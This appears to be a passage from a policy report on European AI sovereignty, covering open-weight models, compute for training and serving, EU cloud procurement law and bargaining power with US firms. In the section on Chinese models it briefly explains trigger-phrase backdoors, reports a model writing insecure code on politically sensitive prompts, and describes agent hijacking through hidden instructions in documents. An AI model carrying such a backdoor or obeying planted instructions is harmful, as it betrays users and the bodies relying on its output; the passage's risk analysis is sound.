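| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | One server with eight of the newest accelerators |

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model when it appeared in July. At 8 bits, the model would need two such servers. Each costs at least several hundred thousand euros, so a hospital group or a large city could afford to run almost any open-weight model for a limited number of users.

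The number of users affects how much hardware a country needs much more than the size of the model does. Suppose a million civil servants each ask 20 questions in an eight-hour day, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. The service would have to produce about 700,000 tokens a second. If a well-run server with eight accelerators produces 10,000 tokens a second, the country needs about 70 servers, or 560 accelerators. AI agents, which work on a task for minutes or hours, can easily use a hundred times as many tokens. With agents, the same civil servants would need 56,000 accelerators, more than twice as many as Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has.

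### What can still be taken away

Nobody can remotely delete weights from a ministry's own servers, and the common open-source licences make it very hard for a developer to withdraw permission. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. But some developers write their own terms. Meta's licence for Llama 4 did not grant EU-based companies the right to use its multimodal models, which process images as well as text. A European authority could also order a public body to stop using a model, though a foreign authority could not.

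Future downloads are less secure because Hugging Face is an American company, and a US order could make it remove files or block foreign users. A region can guard against this cheaply by keeping its own copies, since Kimi K3 would fit on one ordinary hard drive. It should also store the software that runs the model and check that the copy works.

New releases could stop as well. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed that developers of frontier models obtain approval before sharing them abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, consider alarm about the proposal overblown because the draft would automatically approve open-source technology. But Beijing could later tighten the approval procedure. If releases stopped, existing models would keep working, but their knowledge would become outdated and closed models would keep improving.

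The lag might also grow if frontier APIs closed. Open-weight developers can now test their work against the best closed models, and Anthropic accuses some Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers. A worldwide suspension would prevent both, so the lag would probably be longer in a long suspension than it is when measured with APIs open.

### Chinese models in public bodies

The risk to personal data depends mainly on who runs the model. DeepSeek's own chatbot sends users' data to China, and Italy's data protection authority blocked it in January 2025. A European hospital that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers sends no data to the company, and can ensure this by blocking the servers' outgoing connections.

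Local hosting does not remove flaws in the model itself. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and nobody can yet rule this out by inspecting the weights. No public evidence shows that a major Chinese model contains a deliberate backdoor of this kind. But in November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental result of the model's political training, but a public body that used the code would have the same security problem whether or not it was intended.

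CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of comparable US models. However, GLM-5.2 may be better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page so that an AI agent follows them. That resistance matters far more for an assistant that can send emails or change records than for one that only summarises text for a human to read. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants allies to buy American AI, but its results are specific enough for other laboratories to check.

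EU law has no general ban on Chinese models in public bodies, and CADA's sovereignty levels do not cover the model. By contrast, Brand and Lambert report that a US Department of Homeland Security order restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. It is unclear whether the order also covers other companies' models that build on DeepSeek's or were trained on its answers. A European software company that sells to US agencies therefore has a reason to avoid these models even in products for other customers.

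A government that excludes Chinese models can use Amazon Ergo, though this adds about three months of lag on Raschka's measure. A government could instead allow Chinese models for low-risk tasks, scan any code they write, and keep them away from systems that can act without human approval.

### Whether Europe could train its own

Song and colleagues at the Tony Blair Institute concluded that most countries lack the compute to train frontier models, but the final training run may take less compute than many people think. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations (single multiplications or additions) to train. He added that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually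 been too high.

Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed to train a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need about a sixth as many in a year.

Consider a cluster of 25,000 accelerators that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 from 2022. In practice, accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the cluster achieves 40% of its theoretical speed:

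25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Europe already has machines of this size. The table applies the same 40% to them and assumes that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips are 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

| Machine | Accelerators | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster in the example | 25,000 | 116 days |
| Jupiter, in Jülich | About 24,000 | 121 days |
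| Mistral's data centre near Paris, when fully equipped | 13,800 | 84 days |

Older supercomputers are much slower. Leonardo, in Bologna, has almost as many accelerators as Mistral's site but would take more than a year and a half.

A useful fallback could need far less than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Jupiter could do that many in about a week. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute. That estimate is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Kimi K2.5 would still have used much less.

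These figures are strong evidence that Europe has enough chips to train a good model. They do not show that Europe could stay at the frontier, because US companies can combine better algorithms with far more hardware.

### What the calculation leaves out

Before the final training run, developers run many experiments on smaller models to test different designs and data mixtures, and some large runs fail. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to this kind of work rather than to the final training of models it released. A laboratory with just enough accelerators for a 116-day run would have to get nearly everything right the first time. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

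Four months of AI training on Jupiter would also stop research in many other fields, including climate modelling and drug simulation. A government might accept this in an emergency, but probably not for every new generation of models.

A laboratory then needs good data, including material written by experts and practice tasks that teach the model to write software or use tools. It also needs engineers who have kept thousands of chips working together for months and can tell why a large training run is going wrong. Europe has such people, but US companies compete hard for them. A newcomer can learn a lot from published papers and open weights, though these usually leave out the failed attempts.

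Finally, a region needs enough computing capacity to run the model for its users. In the example of civil servants with AI agents, serving a million people in one country would take 56,000 accelerators, while training a model would take fewer than half as many for four months. A region that wants a fallback should therefore spend more on capacity to serve models than on the ability to train them, especially while good open-weight models are free.

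### Mistral as the European case

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, shows how much a European laboratory can do with modest hardware. It launched Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), the company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Under the assumptions above, that is about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the amount in the example. The training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU.

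Mistral published the weights of Large 4 at the end of October and says the model leads open-weight benchmarks in coding and defensive security. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also calls it the best open model built in the West and is marketing it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), an outside review, calls the model "mid-pack", though a large step up for Mistral. It costs $2.10 per million output tokens, about a fifth of the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

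In September, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round (Kitson, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a valuation of €21bn*), and the other investors included the Scaleup Europe Fund. Samsung is one of the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory, so having it as a shareholder may help Mistral get hardware, although there is no public promise of priority.

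Mistral also borrowed €722 million to buy 13,800 GPUs for its site near Paris (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The deal gives Mistral a reliable customer and makes it easier to finance data centres that a European company controls. But accelerators reserved for Microsoft are not available to European hospitals, so a government that counts on Mistral in a crisis should find out who has priority.

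### Whether a slightly older model is good enough

Many people think good-enough models cover most needs. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that companies will increasingly use open-weight models for repetitive automation. Lower prices also favour open-weight models. 凤凰网 cites a web-design test in which GLM-5.2, at $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, at $50. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open-source AI because it gives governments more choice without cutting them off from the frontier. Even ICLE accepts that open-weight models on European clouds work well for many purposes.

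ICLE argues, however, that the economic gap between the best models and the next best is widening. It cites SemiAnalysis's estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion in late 2025 to over $44 billion in spring 2026, while its gross margin on running models rose from under 40% to over 70%. At the spring rate, Anthropic's monthly revenue exceeded what Mistral raised in September. SemiAnalysis also estimates that the productivity gains from frontier models are worth as much as five to ten times what customers pay for the tokens.

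The revenue figures are good evidence that many customers will pay a high price for the best model even when cheaper ones are available. They are weaker evidence of a widening gap, because Anthropic's sales would also grow if more companies started using AI. The estimates also predate Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and a software company's willingness to pay is little evidence of what a tax office needs.

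Open-weight models have caught up with particular closed models before. On SemiAnalysis's composite score, DeepSeek V3 reached 94.1 in December 2024, close to the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. But Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up. An open-weight model will still be able to do the tasks it does well today, but the most profitable new tasks may need a closed model for some months.

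Whether an open-weight model is good enough for a public body depends largely on whether that body has an opponent. A model that translates letters accurately stays just as useful when a better one exists elsewhere, but a team defending a power grid has to keep up with attackers, who can also download open weights. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. A defender with the same model would be on roughly equal terms with a criminal who used it, but six or seven months behind a foreign intelligence service with access to the best closed models.

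## Whether reserving public contracts builds capacity

A region that wants to run AI models itself needs far more servers than European companies own today. Supporters of CADA's upper levels think public purchasing could help pay for them. If they are right, excluding US-owned providers from sensitive contracts could be worthwhile even where it gives little protection against foreign governments, because the contracts would fund European data centres.

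### The argument for guaranteed demand

The argument for reserving public contracts is that they help European cloud companies build capacity. A company with a long ministry contract can borrow from a bank against it, because governments rarely fail to pay, and use the loan to buy servers. Once larger, the company can spread the cost of software and certification over more customers, cut its prices and win private business, which pays for the next data centre.

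CISPE would prefer public buyers to reserve a share of their contracts for sensitive work. At a minimum, it wants them to follow the rule "Buy European - or Ensure Resilience - or Explain". A ministry that found no European service would have to keep control of its systems by other means or justify its choice. CISPE's *Sovereignty Manifesto* (2025), published eight months earlier, asked only that buyers consider certified sovereign services in every tender and that governments help small providers pay for certification. EuroStack, an industry campaign for European digital infrastructure, called for a "Buy European" requirement for public bodies in an open letter in March 2025.

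The European Commission accepts much of this reasoning. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on CADA says European providers lack the stable public contracts that fuelled the early growth of the US cloud companies. The report cites a Dutch audit of 1,588 government cloud services, which found that more than half came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The American precedent is weaker than the Commission suggests. The best-known early contract, the CIA's 2013 deal with Amazon Web Services, was worth up to $600 million over ten years. That was about $60 million a year, or 2% of the company's revenue at the time. The contract probably helped Amazon more by reassuring cautious customers than by paying for data centres.

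### How much demand the rule would reserve

The Commission estimates that public cloud services in the EU will earn about €320 billion in 2030. It assumes that the public sector accounts for 14% of demand and that 10% of public needs fall under levels 3 and 4, which it treats as open only to EU-controlled providers:

€320 billion × 14% × 10% = €4.48 billion a year

The 10% figure is a rough guess based on discussions with three authorities representing about 200 public bodies and a loose comparison with France's SecNumCloud. It is a share of cloud uses, not spending, and one police database can cost more than a hundred small applications. Some of the money would also leave Europe, because a joint venture like S3NS has to pay Google for its software.

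If providers could put 30% of their €4.48 billion annual revenue from the reserved contracts towards repaying five-year loans at 7% interest, they could borrow about €5.5 billion. At Jensen Huang's price of $50–60 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for one AI cluster of a little over 100 megawatts.

| Share of public cloud spending reserved | Revenue a year | Share of the EU cloud market | AI capacity the loans could buy |
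|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, the Commission's estimate for levels 3 and 4 | €4.5 billion | 1.4% | 0.11–0.13 GW |
| 30%, if governments reserved level 2 work too | €13.4 billion | 4.2% | 0.3–0.4 GW |
| All of it | €44.8 billion | 14% | 1.1–1.3 GW |

The last column is an upper limit, because most of this revenue would come from email, databases and other ordinary computing, and European companies already earn some of it.

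The Commission wants European providers to raise their share of the market from 15% to 30% by 2035. Contracts at levels 3 and 4 would supply less than a tenth of that increase. The Commission expects other customers to follow once they see European companies handling the most sensitive work. According to the bill's text, published by the Council of the European Union, private companies in regulated industries also tend to copy public requirements. A bank might well do so, but a retailer that chose its cloud provider on price has little reason to.

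### What a public contract cannot buy

ICLE considers this the best argument for the upper levels, but rejects it. In its view, reserved demand helps an industry that lacks a creditworthy customer, whereas Europe's cloud companies lack advanced chips, grid connections, late-stage capital and frontier models. Public buyers would be limited to what the eligible companies could offer, which might be worse technology. ICLE also expects providers to move engineers from improving their services to meeting the sovereignty criteria.

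ICLE uses *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by European researchers, as an illustration. In it, the public bodies most committed to buying European software pay ransoms to hackers, because others defend themselves with stronger foreign models. The scenario describes one way the policy could fail, but it isn't evidence of how likely that failure is.

ICLE is right about the grid, since a ministry's contract doesn't shorten the queue for grid connections in Frankfurt. Its argument is weaker on capital and chips, because banks and chip suppliers both favour companies with long-term customers. A government could be such a customer, as Microsoft is for Mistral.

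Reserving public contracts builds capacity only if the government promises to buy something. CADA's levels only restrict who may bid, and a bank will not lend much against a company's chance of winning a tender. The Commission's sovereign-cloud contract averages at most €7.5 million a year for each of its four winners, enough to buy perhaps twenty large AI servers a year if a winner spent it on nothing else.

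Other parts of the bill could work against building large clusters. Member states would have to aim to award 25% of their cloud and AI purchasing to innovative small and medium-sized companies. The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The target may be good for competition, but companies that small cannot build a 100-megawatt cluster.

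CADA would also let the Commission buy cloud services on behalf of national authorities. Joint orders could be large enough to interest lenders, and even ICLE recommends pooling demand around capable providers in Europe. But the Commission mainly hopes to save money. It expects joint buying to bring discounts of 20–40% after ten years. These discounts make up a significant part of the €21–61 billion it thinks the whole package would save authorities. Discounts of that size would leave providers with much less to invest.

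A government that wants new capacity should therefore order it explicitly, for example by promising to pay for 5,000 accelerators for five years from a fixed date, whether or not it uses them all.

### What exclusion would cost

SemiAnalysis estimates that a large training run costs 15% more on a Silver-tier cluster than on a Gold-tier one. The estimate depends on "goodput", the share of paid computing time spent on useful work. Thousands of chips train a model in step, so one broken machine can halt them all until engineers restart from the last saved copy. The cost difference for inference is under 1%, probably because servers that answer requests depend on one another much less.

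Under the same model, a training run that costs €100 million on a Gold-tier cluster would cost about €110 million at a hyperscaler and €115 million on a Silver-tier cluster. A European laboratory that had to move from a hyperscaler to Scaleway, which is in the Silver tier, might therefore pay only about 5% more. The model assumes that all providers charge the same hourly price for a chip. These figures do not cover OVHcloud and the other European companies in the lowest tier, where the extra cost could be larger.

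For ordinary cloud services, price matters more than goodput. The Commission cites an estimate by the consultancy BCG that US companies' list prices for sovereign and government clouds are 10–30% higher than for their standard clouds. Paying that premium on €4.48 billion of services would cost public bodies about €450 million to €1.3 billion a year.

European providers told the Commission that they do not need to charge a premium. In tenders that the Commission saw in confidence, price differences for the same level of sovereign service ranged from 10% lower to 12% higher. Bids are better evidence than list prices, but outsiders cannot check these bids. A rule that removed some competitors might also push prices up.

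Estimates for the whole economy are much less certain. In 2023 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, estimated that the ownership conditions then proposed for EUCS would cost from tens of billions to hundreds of billions of euros a year. The range is wide largely because nobody knew how many companies would have to use certified services. These estimates are a poor guide to CADA because, under the Commission's assumptions, its two upper levels would cover about 1.4% of cloud spending.

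The Commission also cites McKinsey's estimates of what AI could add to Europe's economy each year by 2030. The gain is up to €480 billion if Europeans adopt AI widely and European providers capture most of the value, €375 billion if adoption is just as wide but relies on foreign suppliers, and only €80–100 billion if adoption is low. By these estimates, wide adoption adds nearly three times as much as European supply, so a purchasing rule that noticeably slowed adoption could easily cost more than it gained.

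### The bonus for European value

CADA has a milder tool for contracts that remain open to foreign-owned companies. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, Article 32 would make them award points for a bidder's contribution to Europe's cloud and AI industry. The bill's preamble suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. This duty would apply to contracts of any value, according to the law firm Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

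A bidder earns points for strengthening the EU's digital supply chain, using technology developed in the EU, innovating in ways that help European industry, and using European hardware where it is available. Ownership does not decide the score, so a US company with a research laboratory in Munich could earn some of these points, while a French company whose service depends on American software might lose some.

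Suppose a ministry wants an AI system to summarise court files, and gives each bid up to 60 points for quality, 45 for price and 15 for European value. The cheapest bid gets all 45 price points, and a bid that costs twice as much gets half. A US-owned company offers the better system for €10 million. The table compares its bid with a European company's bid at two possible prices.

| | US-owned bidder, €10 million | European bidder, €11 million | European bidder, €12 million |
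|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (60) | 54 | 50 | 50 |
| Price (45) | 45 | 40.9 | 37.5 |
| Score without the bonus (105) | 99 | 90.9 | 87.5 |
| European value (15) | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Total (120) | 102 | 102.9 | 99.5 |

Because of the bonus, the European company wins with a bid of €11 million, but it would still lose at €12 million. The two bids would tie at €11.25 million, so in this tender the bonus makes up for slightly lower quality and a price up to 12.5% higher.

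The first result may be illegal under the bill. Article 32 requires these criteria to be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract", yet any criterion that carries points can decide a close contest. Eubelius calls the combination remarkable. A court could read the clause as requiring only a low weight, which is the most sensible reading, but the losing US bidder would have an obvious ground for complaint. Legislators could avoid the dispute by replacing "not decisive" with a maximum weight.

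Even a clear rule would probably build little capacity. The 15 points are a suggested maximum, so a reluctant buyer could allocate only two points. A bidder also cannot count on the bonus when it borrows, because it learns its score only after bidding.

### The objection that CADA is too weak

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Warso and Irion (2026) criticise the bill from the opposite side to ICLE. They want public purchasing to support an open-source European alternative to the large US platforms, and think CADA is more likely to preserve the status quo.

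Warso and Irion object mainly to the "public order" threshold. It leaves about 70% of public uses at level 1 without any assessment of their sovereignty risks, and US hyperscalers can already meet that level. They fear that the levels would then become a ceiling. A town council that wanted a European provider for its ordinary office software might have no legal basis for demanding more than level 1.

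They would remove the threshold or define it broadly, and allow public bodies to choose higher levels for other work. This would direct more money to European companies, as the table of reserved spending shows. But the EU could hardly rely on the public-order exception in world trade rules if the threshold were removed or defined very broadly.

Some of their other proposals carry less legal risk. They would have public bodies spread work over several cloud providers by default, and turn the bill's encouragement of open source into an "open source first" rule. They would also include critical hardware in the assessment of technological dependence. This would fill a gap, but as a pass-or-fail condition it would exclude every provider of advanced AI, since none can avoid foreign chips. Requiring providers to disclose their hardware suppliers and spare capacity would be more practical.

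### What happened when public bodies moved

The Commission's impact assessment describes plans to move two unnamed public applications from a large commercial cloud to a sovereign platform. One is a heavily used service that costs about €2 million a year to run. The Commission estimates that moving it would take two people six months. The other is a database of 1.5 billion records whose website receives more than 100 million visits a year. Its owners also want to replace proprietary software with open-source programs, which brings the estimate to 8,000 hours of work.

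At the Commission's usual rate of about €500 a day, the first move would cost around €110,000 in staff time and the second around €500,000. Neither seems expensive for a service of that size. But these are planning estimates, and neither application handles personal data or needs to work in real time. A hospital system would require much more testing.

Large organisations have many such applications. The Commission puts the cost of moving at €16.6–18.6 million over five years for a ministry with 1,500 IT systems, and at €3–15 billion for all 6,400 public bodies it considers most critical. Most of that would pay for staff time and for running old and new systems in parallel, rather than for new servers. The Commission's assessment says that nothing in the package obliges a public body to move an existing service, but Article 29 of the bill sets a 12-month limit when a risk assessment requires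 a move. Authorities that had to hurry would probably pay more. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board approved the Commission's assessment only on the third attempt, so its totals deserve some caution.

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has replaced Microsoft's office and email software with open-source programs on most of its computers outside the tax administration. In late 2025 its digital minister expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million that year. This is good evidence that a public body can leave a US supplier at a reasonable price, but we can learn little from it about AI capacity, because office software needs few accelerators.

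In 2012 France committed €75 million to each of two sovereign cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. Neither attracted enough customers, and within about four years their telecoms shareholders had absorbed both. Supporters of reserved contracts can fairly point out that France funded the providers without securing customers for them.

UKCloud, a British company founded in 2011, specialised in serving the public sector and won work from many government bodies. Amazon and Microsoft opened British data centres in 2016 and competed for the same customers. UKCloud went into liquidation in 2022, and its remaining customers had to find other providers. Reserving public contracts for domestic providers might have saved it, but only by keeping departments from using services that many of them preferred.

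## Bargaining power: hosting data centres, lithography machines and market access

A region that depends on foreign models might keep its access if a cut-off would do too much harm to those who ordered it. RAND Europe (2025), the European arm of a US research institute, proposed this approach to the Commission during the consultation on CADA and called it "strategic indispensability". Chatham House, a London think tank, likewise advises smaller powers to trade their specialised strengths for guaranteed long-term access to models. Europe can bargain mainly with sites for data centres, the Dutch company ASML's chip-printing machines, and access to its large market.

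### When a threat deters

A threat deters only if the other side believes it and would lose more if it were carried out than by giving way. Suppose US officials value cutting Europe off from a model at 10 units, and Europe threatens a response that would do the United States 40 units of harm. If the officials see a 20% chance that Europe will act, the expected harm is 8 units and they go ahead. At 50%, it is 20 units and they probably do not. Their estimate of that chance depends largely on how much the response would hurt Europe itself.

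A threat's effect also depends on who would bear the loss. In June the Commerce Department gave the order, but Anthropic lost the sales. A threat against a US company therefore influences the US government only if the company can persuade it. No threat works on officials who act in a hurry without considering the consequences.

### The case for hosting

Power, permits and local opposition increasingly limit data centre construction in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington. A country that could connect large data centres quickly would have something US companies want. Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, calls the resulting bargain "compute-for-access". The country provides the site and the power, and in exchange the AI company pays for the data centre and promises the country the same models that US customers can buy.

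Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he would rather make such deals with the companies than with the US government, which can reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute. He gave the example of US negotiators bringing food safety standards into a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025. A company with billions of dollars invested in a European site would have its own reason to lobby Washington for an exemption.

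ICLE similarly argues that Europe should host enough of the compute that the US uses, under European law, to make the dependence mutual. The most ambitious version of this argument is in Europe 2031, the fictional scenario published in June 2026. In it, the United States starts rationing frontier AI by country in 2029 and halves the allocation for most of Europe. To avoid this, the scenario recommends building data centres on a huge scale with US companies in exchange for guaranteed access.

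Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5% and proposes 15% by 2031. It also estimates that world capacity is growing about 2.2-fold a year, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2031. From these figures one can work out how long new construction would take to make up for the loss of everything in Europe:

| Share of world compute lost | At today's growth | At the growth forecast for 2031 |
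|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 3 weeks | About 12 weeks |
| 15% | About 11 weeks | About 9 months |

Europe could therefore do little harm today by closing its data centres, even if US companies used all of them. A 15% share of a slow-growing market would give it serious bargaining power. The calculation somewhat understates the damage to individual companies because it leaves out money already spent on the sites and customers who need a server nearby.

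Reaching 15% would be extremely difficult because it would take about 55 gigawatts, up from about 2 at the end of 2026. Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, calculates that this much capacity would use 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024. At Jensen Huang's prices, the capacity would cost around $3 trillion. US companies would pay for much of it, but Kaltheuner expects them to ask for tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity in return. Europe 2031 itself estimates that most of the additional sites would open only in 2030 or 2031.

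A smaller programme could still interest individual companies. Leicht thinks a country that can get a gigawatt running within one to two years has a good basis for a deal. Frankfurt and Dublin cannot do that, but a Nordic site or an old industrial site with a large grid connection might.

### What a host state could compel

If a US company broke such a deal, the host government could forbid it to remove the accelerators and, if a suitable law were in place, take over the data centre. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a takeover would have to be in the public interest, and the government would have to pay fair compensation.

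A court could also order the company's European subsidiary to keep serving its customers. The subsidiary would then face contradictory orders from two countries. The EU's 1996 blocking statute addresses such conflicts by forbidding companies in the EU to obey certain US laws, mostly sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission could try to add a US export rule on AI to the laws the statute covers.

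The statute does not guarantee continued service, however. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Telekom Deutschland's decision to end its contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The Court held that judges can annul such a termination, but must check whether this would burden the company disproportionately. A US cloud company whose managers faced prosecution at home would have a strong argument that it would. A court order is also useless if the subsidiary cannot run the model without its parent.

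### Whether a seized model would keep running

A European government with an unencrypted copy of a US model's weights and enough compute could run the model indefinitely. But the maker can encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in the United States. A running server has the decrypted weights in its memory but loses them when it is switched off, and the maker could switch it off remotely before any official reached the building.

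The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) points out that US companies may refuse to place frontier weights in Europe, or the officials who license them may refuse to allow it, unless the sites can resist theft. The hardware encryption that would satisfy them would also prevent a European government from accessing the weights. The host is therefore likely to get either frontier weights it cannot seize or none.

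If engineers in Europe did get a working copy, they would lose the maker's help in stages.

| What stops | When users would notice | Can Europeans replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and administrator accounts | Within minutes, or at the next restart | Only if someone in Europe already holds a copy |
| The maker's support engineers | At the first serious fault | Partly, with experienced staff |
| Security fixes and updated misuse filters | Within weeks or months | Partly |
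| New versions of the model | Within about three to ten months, when open-weight models catch up | Yes, by switching to one of those |
| Spare accelerators | Over several years | Only by taking them from other machines |

Spare parts would be the least urgent problem. If 5% of the accelerators failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 86% would still work after three years.

A host could try to solve the problem of the keys by contract, with the AI company leaving them with an independent agent who would release them if the company stopped providing the service. Business customers sometimes make this arrangement for a software supplier's code. But an AI company would probably not want a foreign government to be able to obtain its most valuable asset, and the Commerce Department could forbid the release with another letter.

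A right to the accelerators seems more realistic. The contract could provide that if the company withdraws its models from the host country for any reason, a local operator may run other models on the machines until access returns. The words "for any reason" matter because commercial contracts usually excuse a company from performing when a government order prevents it. The clause would give the country emergency capacity, though not access to the frontier model, and would make the threat more credible because nobody would need to pass a law first.

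### Caffarra's objection

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, a leader of the EuroStack campaign, thinks this approach would leave Europe more dependent. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, mainly attacks Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine". By her account, he now accepts that hosting data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy" by itself, and wants European manufacturers to combine their factories and data with US frontier models. Governments would encourage and subsidise joint ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. Each side would then need the other too much to cheat it.

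Caffarra replies that the side with better alternatives takes most of the profit. Before the deal, a German machine-builder can choose among several models. Once it has rebuilt its production around one model and the cloud that comes with it, switching would be slow and expensive, while the AI company can work with other manufacturers. The AI company can then raise prices or worsen its terms.

Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, does not trust contracts to prevent this. She writes that "in the long-term, contracts are almost never enforceable" because circumstances change. A useful factory model would also need access to the company's processes, trade secrets, prices, profit margins and correspondence, and she asks why anyone should believe that this information would stay in Europe.

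Caffarra draws her historical evidence from search engines and app stores. European companies built businesses on them, believing that a search engine needs websites and an app store needs apps. That was true, but with two large app stores and about two million apps, the stores could do without any particular app. She thinks the same mistake with AI would move Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory. She wants Europe to build its own compute and models, and notes that open-weight models have made the best US models less indispensable. She also complains that the people promoting the "middle power" strategy say too little about who funds them.

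The argument is strong against exclusive joint ventures but applies less well to data centres. A factory that ties itself to one model gives up its alternatives, whereas a US company that builds a data centre in Finland is itself committed, because it cannot move the building. Economists have long observed that governments gain bargaining power over foreign mining and oil companies once those companies have invested. The effect is weaker for AI hardware because chips lose much of their value within a few years, and the host country then needs the company to invest again.

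A manufacturer could also make it easier to switch models by testing its software on a second model, keeping its data in a form that other models can use, and having an open-weight model ready on its own servers. This costs money and may reduce performance somewhat. But Siemens or Airbus would negotiate from a much better position than an app developer, especially with several AI companies competing for its business.

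Washington has made concessions when foreign buyers had an alternative. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, recalls that the Trump administration relaxed its controls on Nvidia chips for China in 2025 because it feared Chinese buyers would turn to Huawei. This supports Caffarra's point about alternatives and suggests that good open-weight models could improve Europe's terms with US companies even if few Europeans used them.

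Caffarra's plan to build everything in Europe would be expensive and would at first rely on the American technology it is meant to replace. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and around three million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to build a true frontier model. The US government could refuse to export those chips. In Reed's published highlights of the same interview, Leicht adds that the project would initially need American coding agents too, which the US government or their makers could also withhold. A smaller European programme based on open-weight models would be much less exposed to such restrictions.

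Neither of them shows that hosting would make the dependence equal. Leicht refers only to "some minimal mutual dependency". Kaltheuner goes further, writing that a guarantee which holds "only as long as it costs Washington nothing" is not a guarantee. She thinks the scenario refutes its own advice, since the United States rations Europe's compute in 2029 anyway. Her criticism is a little unfair, because in that version of the scenario Europe never builds more than about 8% of the world's compute. But the data centres in the scenario do not protect Europe on their own, and a US company can use a site in France to serve customers in Texas. A host that wants capacity for its own hospitals during a shortage would have to reserve a share in the contract.

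### ASML

ASML is the only company that makes machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The light's wavelength of 13.5 nanometres allows much finer lines than older machines can print economically. TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Intel and Micron all use EUV machines. ASML also makes most of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan in that market.

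Europe 2031 treats the supply of EUV lithography machines as one of the main limits on AI compute. It projects about 700 machines worldwide by 2031 and estimates that half their output could supply 390–430 gigawatts of AI capacity over the preceding five years. The Dutch government could in principle slow that growth because it already controls exports of EUV machines.

Using this power against the United States would be awkward. Most American accelerators come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so the Dutch would have to stop deliveries to Taiwan, which had done nothing to Europe. New machines take months to install and wafers then take months to produce, so US companies might not notice a chip shortage for a year or more, and by then Europe would be short of chips too.

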